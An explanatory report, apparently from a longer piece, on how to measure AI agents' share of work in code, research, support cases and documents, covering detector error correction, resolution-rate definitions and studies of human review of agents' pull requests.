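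The test's labels are uncertain, because a commit counts as "human" if nobody found an agent's marker on it. Some of the 590 apparent false alarms per 10,000 could be unmarked agents' work, in which case the detector's precision is higher than 0.332. On the other hand, agents' commits with their markers removed for a test may be easier to recognise than commits whose authors never disclosed using an agent. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know which way these problems bias the results, and they plan to inspect the highest-scoring "human" commits by hand.

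### Why 97.2% was possible in another study

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, reported a far higher score for an easier task. The software identified which of five agents had produced each of AIDev's agent pull requests, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.2%.

None of the pull requests in the test came from people working without agents, so the test could not show how often the software mistakes a person's work for an agent's. The software's 97.2% score therefore doesn't measure how well it tells the two apart. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the software to flag agents' work submitted under people's accounts, but leaves testing it on such work for the future.

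The average also depends mostly on Codex, which produced most of the pull requests and was easy to recognise by its multi-line commit messages. The software identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and labelled most of the others as Devin's. Giving the five agents equal weight would lower the F1 score to about 89%.

A high F1 score can be misleading even when a test includes people. In the main test by Horikawa and colleagues, the best detector scored 0.919 on weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. A program that labelled every commit human would score about 0.912 without finding a single agent.

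### Correcting the total for the detector's mistakes

An organisation that only wants the agents' share doesn't need to know which changes they made. If it knows how often the detector errs, it can correct the total. Let *p* be the true share of changes that agents made and *q* the fraction the detector flags. Let *t* be the true-positive rate, the fraction of agents' changes it flags (the same thing as recall), and *f* the false-positive rate, the fraction of human changes it flags. Then:

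*q* = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving this for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a company's changes, and it appears in tests to catch 60% of agents' changes and wrongly flag 9% of human ones. The estimated share written by agents is (12 − 9) ÷ (60 − 9), or 5.9%, about half the share flagged. If the false-positive rate is 7% instead, the estimate rises to (12 − 7) ÷ (60 − 7), or 9.4%. If the rate is 12%, the estimate is zero, because every flag could be a false alarm.

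Scanning more changes makes *q* more exact, but it doesn't reduce any error in *f*.

Once agents do most of the work, the false-positive rate matters less than the true-positive rate. If the detector flags 50% of the changes, lowering *f* from 9% to 7% raises the estimate only from 80% to 81%. With *f* at 9%, the estimate rises from 80% to 89% if the detector catches 55% of agents' changes instead of 60%.

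The false-positive and true-positive rates are both likely to change over time. Horikawa and colleagues found that people's own commit messages grew longer after AI assistants appeared, and that their changes touched more lines per file. A false-positive rate measured on old human commits would therefore probably be too low for recent ones, making the estimated share too high. New models and changes to an agent's default messages can alter the true-positive rate.

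### The 29% estimate for Python code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in the journal *Science*, applied this correction to more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of functions in US developers' code in the programming language Python. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.)

The data behind this figure are much older than the paper, though its abstract calls it the current share. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, the announcement from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, dates the figure to early 2025 in some places. But Frank Neffke, one of the researchers, dates it to the last quarter of 2024, and the accompanying chart ends that year. For the same period, the announcement gives shares of 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India,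 15% for Russia and 12% for China.

The date also means that the 29% includes hardly any agents' work. The earliest pull request by any agent that Horikawa and colleagues studied dates from December 24, 2024. Most of the AI-written functions presumably came from autocomplete and chat assistants, so the estimate is a useful starting point for AI-assisted code but of very little use for measuring agents' work.

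The preprint *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes a classifier trained to distinguish AI-written functions from human-written ones. The researchers gathered about 4,000 functions that people had written, partly by sampling GitHub code from 2018, before AI coding tools. One language model described what each function did, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.964 on examples not used in training.

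Daniotti and colleagues' result is much better than the 0.716 that Horikawa and colleagues got from code alone, but the tasks were very different. Daniotti and colleagues tested complete functions that a model had written from scratch. Real commits also contain fragments, edits to old code and passages that a person and an AI both worked on. To reduce this mismatch, Daniotti's team counted a function only if the commit changed more than 80% of its lines.

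Both error rates come from the test data. If developers tidy up AI-written functions before committing them, the detector would miss more of them than it did in the test, and the true share would be above 29%. If people have started to write more like the models since 2018, the detector would wrongly flag more of their functions, and the true share would be lower. The increase from about 5% in 2022 to 29% is too large to dismiss as a change in how people write, but the exact percentage is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

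### AI-written text in scientific papers

Researchers who study scientific papers have the same problem, because few authors declare that they used AI. Many of these researchers look for words that language models use unusually often. Such a word can be a very weak detector, and the correction formula still applies.

Suppose a word would appear in 2% of abstracts if nobody used AI, and it now appears in 7%. At least 5% of abstracts must have had help from AI. The real share could be far higher, since most AI-assisted abstracts won't contain that word. If the word appears in 12% of AI-assisted abstracts, the estimated share is (7 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2), or 50%.

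Excess-vocabulary studies get the expected frequency, the 2%, by extrapolating from the word's frequency in the years before language models. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) treats the difference between the actual and expected frequency as a lower bound. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) uses the highest of the lower bounds it calculates. It examined the full text of open-access biomedical papers and found that 89% showed an excess of such vocabulary by the end of 2025. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of at least 13.5% for biomedical abstracts in 2024. Some of the gap may come from using full papers, which give AI-favoured words many more places to appear.

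Mixture models also use samples of AI-generated text, so they can estimate the share directly. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) describes the usual version. Its authors measured how often each word appears in sentences by people and in sentences by AI. From these frequencies they calculated the probability of a given sentence *x* under human writing, *P*(*x*), and under AI writing, *Q*(*x*). If a fraction α of the sentences came from AI, the probability of seeing *x* is:

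(1 − α) × *P*(*x*) + α × *Q*(*x*)

The estimate is then the α that makes the whole collection of sentences most probable. In earlier tests, the error was below 3.5%, and having AI proofread a human text raised the estimate only slightly.

That accuracy applies to text like the test samples. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* warns that its estimate describes a group of papers, not any one of them. Other studies have used the method on single papers, including *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025). A single paper has few sentences to average over, so its estimate will be much noisier, although averages across many papers may still be informative.

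*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) discusses two weaknesses of vocabulary methods. Nobody can observe how often a word would have appeared without language models, so the estimate depends on how researchers extend the trend from before those models. The words also become less common as models change. In the example above, suppose half of all abstracts still have AI help, but with newer models the word appears in 7% of assisted abstracts instead of 12%. The word's overall frequency falls to 4.5%, and anyone still using the old 12% would estimate that the assisted share had halved to 25%.

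Detectors that classify each article can give far lower figures. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles published since January 2022, or 2.7%. This doesn't contradict the 89%, because the average includes months before ChatGPT existed, and flagging a passage of AI-generated text is a stricter test than finding a few extra AI-favoured words.

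The detector also seems to miss many AI-assisted articles. It flagged only six of the fifteen articles that disclosed a language model's help with the writing. If it catches just 40% of AI-assisted articles and never flags one written without AI, the corrected share would be 2.7% ÷ 0.40, or nearly 7%. But fifteen articles are far too few to rely on, and some of those authors may have used AI only for light editing. Only 3.1% of the flagged articles disclosed AI use, so counting disclosures would have produced an even lower estimate.

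These studies measure AI-assisted writing, so a researcher who wrote every sentence and asked a chat assistant to improve the English could count the same as one whose agent drafted the paper.

### What each method can support

Surveys are most useful for tracking trends, if the question and the group of respondents stay the same. They can show that AI's share of the work roughly doubled in half a year, but not that it rose by exactly 18 points. Detectors are less reliable for trends unless someone keeps measuring their error rates, because a new message template can look like a change in how much work agents do.

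Researchers can use a corrected detector count to estimate agents' share of a large population, such as all Python code on GitHub, if they have enough recent examples of known authorship. A small organisation rarely has enough. If the company in the worked example measured its 9% false-positive rate on only 100 human-written changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%, and agents' share could be anywhere from zero to about 15%. The company would need roughly 3,000 such changes to reduce the margin of error on the false-positive rate to one percentage point.

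A simpler method for a team like the shop's would be to pick some merged changes at random each week and ask the developers how they made them while they still remember. With 100 changes and a true share of 6%, the margin of error would be about five points, assuming honest answers. Developers also wouldn't have to average a month's work in their heads.

None of these methods can establish whether an agent wrote a particular change. In the study by Horikawa and colleagues, even among the 1% of commits that one detector scored highest, only 31.6% were known to be agents' work. If a developer wrote 50 commits by hand, the best detector would wrongly flag about three of them on average, and the developer would have no obvious way to prove it.

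## Counting research tasks, support cases and documents

A merged pull request gives a team a finished item to count, an acceptance date and a list of the lines that changed. Most other work leaves a much thinner record. If Ruth asks an agent to find out why customers abandon their baskets, the result may be a chart, a paragraph in a chat channel or a decision to drop the question, and nobody has to formally accept it. A support customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. A report has a final version, but the file seldom shows which sentences an agent drafted.

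### What OpenAI measures in its research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave three kinds of figures for agents in the company's research organisation, of which running time is the simplest. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Calendar days include weekends, so this is about eight agent-workdays per working day for someone who works five days a week. The increase since August was therefore probably larger than it appears from the two published numbers.

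Running time measures effort. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total, while one that does a day of human work in 20 minutes adds a twenty-fourth of a workday.

OpenAI also sorted agents' tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, by type of activity. It used a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which has six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote. Token counts are a poor measure of how much each activity matters, because a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence, while the code for a minor experiment can take thousands of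 words.

The third kind of figure is the success rate. An AI classifier examined agents' sessions from January to July, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months. An intervention could presumably range from a one-line correction to a new plan.

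The charts leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100 and fail at 20, and the classifier marks the other 40 as uncertain. The published success rate would be 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. These rates aren't comparable with the September ones, which included successes where a person had stepped in.

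Success rates differed widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

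OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to give agents. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half serving code, its overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers then gave it four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the rate would rise to 68% even if the agent hadn't improved. I would be surprised if the choice of tasks explained the whole doubling, since models improved so much in those months, but the published rates don't separate the two causes.

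### Effort, success and share of finished work

None of these figures is the agent-authored share. Suppose a research team finishes 250 tasks of equal size every month. In May the researchers hand 100 of them to agents, which complete half unaided, and people finish the rest. In June the researchers hand over only the 40 easiest.

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays | 300 | 100 |
| Human workdays | 100 | 100 |
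| Tasks handed to agents | 100 | 40 |
| Tasks agents completed unaided | 50 | 32 |
| Agents' part of the effort | 75% | 50% |
| Agents' success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Agents' share of finished tasks | 20% | 13% |

The success rate went up while the share went down. If every task has equal weight and someone eventually finishes all of them, the two are related as follows:

share = fraction of tasks handed to agents × success rate

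To convert OpenAI's 46% into a share, we would need to know what percentage of its two-to-four-hour tasks researchers hand to agents. Agents would complete 14% of these tasks unaided if researchers handed over 30%, and 37% if they handed over 80%.

This share is strict because agents get no credit for tasks in which a person had to help. In the May example, agents may have done most of the work on some of the other 50 tasks before a person stepped in. A looser authorship rule could therefore raise their share from 20% to as much as 40%.

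A task that looks complete may also not be good enough to use. According to TechRadar, apparently finished assignments at OpenAI can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of six models, including the most capable public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees. A count of finished research would need to include only results that someone accepted, including negative ones, since a researcher's task is often to find out whether an idea works.

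The amount of code is an incomplete measure of research because coding is only part of the job. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code as they used to. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if the estimate is right, it measures how much more people get done with agents, not how much of the research agents did.

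### Who had the idea

Unlike a line of code, a research result may not have a single author, because it can combine one person's idea with an agent's code and a second person's analysis. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training) credited people with every central idea, though agents helped implement those ideas.

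For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Neither contribution would count under an authorship rule based on who wrote the code, and a rule based on who had the idea would be hard to apply to the second. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

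Anthropic's index of research automation comes closer to measuring authorship. It is the source of the company's 26% figure for work that Claude led. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates that figure to August and gives less than 1% for February. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work that AI does end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task, but a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. At level 4, or "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

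The index can include tasks that nobody gave to an agent, which a success rate leaves out. Its main weakness is that each rating depends on judgement. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the boundary between levels 3 and 4 separates Anthropic's 26% from its figure of more than 90%. Anthropic rated its work from Slack messages and other internal documents, so tasks that people discussed at length may be easier to rate than routine ones that nobody mentioned.

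### Who resolved a support case

Customer service has a more established measure, the resolution rate, partly because some companies charge for each resolution. The software company Intercom sells an AI support agent called Fin. As Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a conversation as a resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an "assumed resolution" and charges $0.99 for either kind.

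| What happens | Does it count as Fin's resolution? | Does Intercom charge for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer replies "That helped" | Yes | Yes |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves, frustrated | Yes | Yes |
| Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person | No | No |
| Fin asks a question and the customer never replies | No | No |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | No longer | No longer |
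| Fin follows a procedure that the company designed to end with a person | No | Yes |

The last row dates from March 2026, when Intercom began charging for planned handoffs as well as resolutions. An invoice can therefore list more successful "outcomes" than there were cases Fin resolved. Anyone who calculated the agent's share from the invoice would credit Fin with cases that a person had to finish.

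If a customer asks for a person, the conversation normally doesn't count for Fin. But Fin can be set to collect information before handing over, and if the customer then stops replying, the conversation counts as resolved, according to Sher's page. For the customer, this looks much more like giving up than getting an answer. Elsewhere on the same page, there is no charge whenever a customer explicitly asks for a person, so it isn't clear which rule applies.

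A conversation can also count as Fin's resolution when a person solved the problem. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a forum thread started by a customer called bosbeest, Intercom's staff corrected an earlier statement that a reply from a human colleague would stop a conversation from counting as Fin's. If Fin gives a shopper the wrong returns address and a clerk sends the right one before the shopper asks for help, the conversation can still count as resolved by Fin.

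The resolution rate can also undercount work written by AI. Intercom offers human support staff an assistant, also called Copilot, that drafts answers. If a staff member pastes in a complete answer from Copilot, the resolution rate excludes the case because a person resolved it, even though AI wrote the reply. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines a separate rate for conversations in which staff copied one of these answers.

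Customers who return are hard to track. Intercom removes a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, even in a later billing period. For customers who start a new conversation, it has a "recontact rate" covering the 24, 48 or 72 hours after a resolution. The new conversation may be about something else, so a recontact doesn't prove that the first answer failed. Another forum thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), raises the case of a customer who returns by another route. If a shopper gets a useless answer in the chat window and phones the next morning, the chat could still count as a resolution even though a clerk did all the useful work.

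### How one support desk gets four percentages

The choice of total matters as much here as it does for code. Fin's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a company with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin is active in 750, gets the chance to answer in 500 and resolves 250. Until mid-2026, Intercom calculated the resolution rate as 250 ÷ 750, or 33%. It now leaves out conversations in which Fin had no chance to answer, for instance because the company had told it to pass that topic to a person, so the rate for the same month becomes 250 ÷ 500, or 50%.

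The new rate is a better measure of Fin's performance, but as with VS Code's trailer, a chart that mixes the two definitions would show a false jump. Intercom lets users compare the old and new figures, and its "automation rate", which divides by all conversations, stays at 25% throughout. Only the automation rate resembles an agent-authored share.

Suppose the shop has the same totals, but only 100 of the 250 customers confirmed that Fin had helped. The other 150 left without replying after Fin answered. A further 150 customers left without a resolution or a handoff, some before asking anything. The remaining 600 reached a person.

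| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolutions | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| Fin's automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |
| Conversations without a handoff | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
| Fin's resolution rate | 250 ÷ 500 | 50% |

The 40% follows the definition in Workato's *AgentX Support*, the documentation for a competing product. Workato's "self service rate" divides conversations without a handoff by all conversations, so the rate rises when a customer gives up before getting an answer. Workato lists confirmed resolutions separately.

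The shop could improve on all four by asking a random sample of the silent customers whether Fin solved their problem. If 30% said no, Fin's total would fall from 250 to 205, or 20.5% of conversations. This percentage still wouldn't measure Fin's share of the support work. If each conversation that Fin resolved would have taken a clerk five minutes, and each of the others fifteen, Fin did 1,025 of the 12,950 minutes of work, or about 8%.

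### What is missing from a report that is 95% complete

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, says Claude produces financial statements and gets the company's monthly financial review 90–95% complete (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*). Rao didn't define the percentage, which could refer to the text, the steps or the time.

Suppose the shop's accountant used to spend 40 hours on a monthly review of 40 paragraphs. An agent now drafts the whole review, and the accountant spends two hours rewriting two paragraphs and another six checking figures against the accounts. The draft was 95% complete measured by paragraphs, but 80% complete measured by hours saved. If one of the two rewritten paragraphs gave the wrong profit, the draft was of no use until the accountant fixed it.

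The remaining 5–10% could be text that Claude can't write, such as the reason for a delayed payment that someone explained over lunch. It could also be checking, or deciding what the directors need to know. A record based on edits is especially likely to miss checking, because an accountant who verifies 200 figures and finds no mistakes leaves the file unchanged, as if they had never opened it.

Reports often reuse old text. If an agent copies last month's description of the business into this month's review, comparing the review with a blank page counts paragraphs that the accountant wrote years ago as the agent's work.

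Session logs are less useful for measuring documents than for measuring code. Anthropic had a model label Claude Code sessions from their transcripts and found that 13% produced analysis or prose. It checked the labels against automatic records of changed lines of code, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or modifying code had such changes. This check is much weaker for a session that produced a market analysis, since the result may have ended up in an email.

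### Disclosure statements in scholarly papers

Academic publishing is one of the few fields where authors routinely have to declare their use of AI. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has told journals to ask authors whether they used AI tools and have them describe how. It also rules out naming a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for the work. In the publisher Elsevier's standard statement, authors name the tool and why they used it, then affirm that they reviewed and edited the output and take full responsibility for the paper.

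These statements make clear who is responsible for a paper, as the sign-off does for a contribution to the Linux kernel. They generally don't require authors to state how much of the text came from AI, which passages it wrote or how heavily people revised them. An author who used AI only to polish the English and one whose agent wrote the first draft could both truthfully declare that they used an AI tool to prepare the manuscript and reviewed its output.

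Counting disclosures gives at best the number of AI-assisted papers, and that number is too low because few authors disclose their use of AI. Requiring authors to state a percentage might not help much, since they would have to guess it. They could more easily list the parts that an agent drafted and the parts that people rewrote.

### One record for all three kinds of work

A record of a research task, support case or document could use the same four entries: the item someone accepted, the agent's part in it, the changes people made and the checks people carried out.

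| | Research task | Support case | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted item | A result that the project's lead accepts, including a negative one | A problem that the customer confirms is solved | The version that someone issues or files |
| Agent's part | The steps it did, such as the idea, code, experiment or analysis | Whether it answered the customer or drafted a clerk's answer | The sections and figures it drafted |
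| Human changes | Each intervention and what it altered | Replies or corrections from a clerk | Text and figures changed after the draft |
| Human checks | Who repeated or examined which results | Who read the conversation, if anyone | Who compared which figures with the accounts |

For the monthly review, the accountant could write: "Issued June 4. Agent drafted all 40 paragraphs from the accounts. I rewrote two, including the profit figure. I checked every figure in the tables but not the forecasts." This takes a minute to write, and a reader can then apply any limit on how much of the review a human may have written, without asking the accountant. The entry for checks should never be blank, because a blank could mean that nobody checked the work or that nobody filled in the form.

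Support cases need a further category for customers who leave without confirming anything. The shop could report these cases as "outcome unknown" and give the agent's share with and without them.

The shop also needs records of work that no agent touched, so that it can calculate the agents' share of the total. Recording everything would be a nuisance for a support desk with 1,000 conversations a month, but a random sample of 100 would give the agents' share to within about ten percentage points at worst.

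An organization should report the shares for research, support cases and documents separately. Suppose agents produced 250 of 1,000 resolved cases, 4 of 12 research results and 2 of 3 reports in a month. The pooled share is 256 of 1,015, or 25%, the same as the share for support cases alone. It would still be about 25% if agents had produced none of the research or reports.

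## What authorship labels and approvals show about human review

The accountant's note on the monthly review recorded both what an agent drafted and what a person checked. A co-author trailer on a commit records only that an agent took part in the work. It looks the same whether a person read every line or none of them.

### What a co-author label leaves out

Commits that received very different amounts of human review can carry the same authorship label. Suppose Ruth and Owen each give Claude Code a task. Owen reads every edit before allowing it and rejects two. Ruth grants all permissions at the start and leaves it to run unattended. Both commits end with the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

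Git doesn't verify the label either, so *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which searches for agents' work in security fixes, treats every trailer as a declaration and avoids the term "verified authorship".

Account names don't reliably show human checking either. In the mathematical proof project where agents wrote everything, 83.3% of the commits were under people's accounts, according to *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*. Some agent sessions ran on people's computers and committed their work under the owners' names.

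*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI policies at 118 popular GitHub projects, of which 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required a person to be involved. A trailer can satisfy only the disclosure requirement. The paper's own survey of 239 practitioners found that reviewers cared about whether someone had tested the code beyond the automatic checks, would answer questions about it and would maintain it once merged, none of which a trailer shows.

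### What review records add

Each GitHub review records an account, a time, the version of the code it applies to and a state, such as a comment, an approval or a request for changes. These records show whether anyone responded to a change before it was merged, but not how carefully they read it. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 agent pull requests and note that a 30-second "Looks Good To Me" and a thorough review are identical in such data.

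The reviewer may also be an agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* separates people's reviews from agents' reviews in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars.

| Pull requests | Number | Had any recorded review | Had reviews from agents only (of those with a review) | Had a person take part (of all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents', in all the projects | 33,596 | 38.6% | 58.8% | 15.9% |
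| Agents', in projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 71.1% | 57.6% | 30.1% |
| People's, in those same projects | 5,574 | 65.5% | 52.9% | 30.8% |

The 71% figure covers only projects for which the researchers had pull requests from both agents and people, and it includes reviews by agents. Excluding agent reviews lowers the figure to 30.1%, because 57.6% of the agents' reviewed pull requests had no human reviewer.

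People took part about equally often in agents' and people's pull requests, but 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's. The researchers classed most of the rest as "human review", a category that includes "lgtm" and "thanks" because they couldn't reliably separate such remarks from real criticism. The 30.1% is therefore the share of pull requests in which a person wrote something. Presumably, a person commented on the quality of the code in fewer of them.

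A pull request can also receive reviews or comments without being approved. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied pull requests meant to make software faster. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of agents' pull requests and 95% of people's, but a third party approved only 35% of agents' and 53% of people's. One project, crewAI, accounts for a large part of the gap in approvals. A third party approved 31 of its 283 agent pull requests and 205 of its 284 human ones.

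Until recently, an approval was at least a fairly good sign that someone had used a human account. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found 281 pull requests in AIDev on which only review agents had commented. No agent had approved any of them or formally requested changes.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a September change that lets administrators allow Copilot's approvals to count toward the number a project requires. The option is off by default and in public preview. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had let Copilot automatically review pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Since the approval change, counting human approvals requires checking which account gave each one.

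### Is the person who asked for the change its author or its reviewer?

In the postcode repair, Ruth asked for the change and Owen approved it. If Ruth had reviewed the agent's work in Owen's place, an analyst could call the agent the author and Ruth an independent reviewer, or call the agent Ruth's tool and say she reviewed her own work.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, show how much the results depend on this choice. They collected the full histories of 2,860 public projects that each had pull requests from both agents and people, and sorted the merged pull requests by which people took part in the review. The percentages are averages across projects.

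| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is considered the author, the person who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer. On that basis, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review (40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8), compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is considered only a tool, the 40.1% reviewed only by the person who invoked it no longer count. That leaves 25.4% with independent review, about half the rate for people's pull requests.

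Which description is better depends on what the review is supposed to catch. Ruth could notice that the agent had broken the address form, so her review is a check on the agent. But if she had misunderstood the fault when she described it, she would probably approve a change that did exactly what she asked. A rule meant to stop one person from putting harmful code into the product also requires a reviewer other than Ruth. GitHub takes the stricter view for its own agent and doesn't count the requester's approval toward the required number.

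Another reason to read the 40.1% cautiously is that it measures only who took part, so a person who just wrote "merging now" could fall into the same category as one who spent an hour testing the change.

Which account opens a pull request can determine whether someone is counted as an author or a reviewer, without the analyst noticing. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) counted merged pull requests whose only comments or reviews, if any, came from AI bots or the account that opened them.

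| Who opened the merged pull request | No outside comment or review |
|---|---|
| A person's account, with an agent's help | 79.0% |
| An agent's own account | 1.7% |
| A person's account, with no known agent | 19.8% |

The table shows a lot of outside review of agents' work when an agent submits it and hardly any when a person does, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people check the first kind more closely. A comment counts as outside review only if it comes from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. Suppose Ruth asks Devin for a change, reads it and writes a comment. Her comment counts because Devin's account opened the pull request. If she uses Claude Code instead, her own account opens the pull request, and the same comment doesn't count.

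Part of the difference could still be real. Gao and colleagues suspect that people mostly use agents in this way for easy changes. Chung and Hassan also found that 76.5% of pull requests from OpenAI's agent were merged or closed without a recorded review stage, while 90.3% of Copilot's went to review. Within 34 projects that used both kinds of tool, the difference in human approval partly reversed, so the projects' own rules probably matter as well as the tools.

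### Whether people are reviewing more or less of agents' code

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026. The share for people's pull requests held steady at about 14%.

These figures differ from the 34.5% in the table because the averages are calculated differently. The trend pools all the pull requests in a month, so large projects dominate it. The table gives every project equal weight and covers the whole period, including the early months when many agent changes had no review.

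| Project | Merged agent pull requests | Without human review |
|---|---|---|
| One large project | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Three small projects | 20 each | 0 |
| One small project | 40 | 40 (100%) |

The pooled rate is 130 ÷ 1,000, or 13%. The average of the five projects' rates is 22%, and the median project's rate is zero. The median project's rate was also close to zero in every month of the real data. The pooled rate is the right one for estimating how much agent code gets merged without a recorded human review, while the average across projects shows more about how commonly projects skip review.

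A single rate also hides which kinds of changes people merge without review. Among projects that merged some agent pull requests without review, the rate of unreviewed merges was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. People seem to be choosing to spend review time where mistakes would do more harm, rather than being generally careless.

The records of one private company show the opposite trend. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. As AI came to write about 90% of pull requests and the load on each reviewer doubled, the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

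Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to have a human review as the same developer's other pull requests that month. The decline in human review therefore seems to have affected the company's code in general, and comparing labelled with unlabelled pull requests would not have revealed it.

The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at around 50%. As a result, the share of human-reviewed pull requests with no written comment rose from a bit over half to roughly 70%.

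Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of something similar in public projects. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews for 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests each. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviews averaged 1.01 comments on specific lines in the tenth where reviewers had the least experience with agents, and 0.79 in the tenth where they had the most.

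Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to comment less. However, better code would have the same effect, since reviewers who find fewer mistakes comment less and approve more. The study did not measure the code's quality, and the agents all received updates during those months.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of Yu's, but both could be right. Agarwal's team measured how many pull requests had any human review, and Yu's team measured what reviewers did during a review. A project could start reviewing every agent change while writing less about each one. The studies also cover different periods. Yu's data end in mid-2025, when the share of pull requests without human review was still high.

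### Reading that leaves no trace

All of these studies rely on GitHub records, which can miss human review. If a reviewer reads a change carefully, finds nothing wrong and tells a colleague in person, the pull request doesn't record it. The same is true when a developer checks an agent's work on their own computer before opening the pull request.

Researchers also define human review differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts a pull request without review comments as not reviewed, even if someone approved it. Under that rule, about 21% of the private company's latest pull requests would have counted as human-reviewed, rather than the 68% that He and colleagues report.

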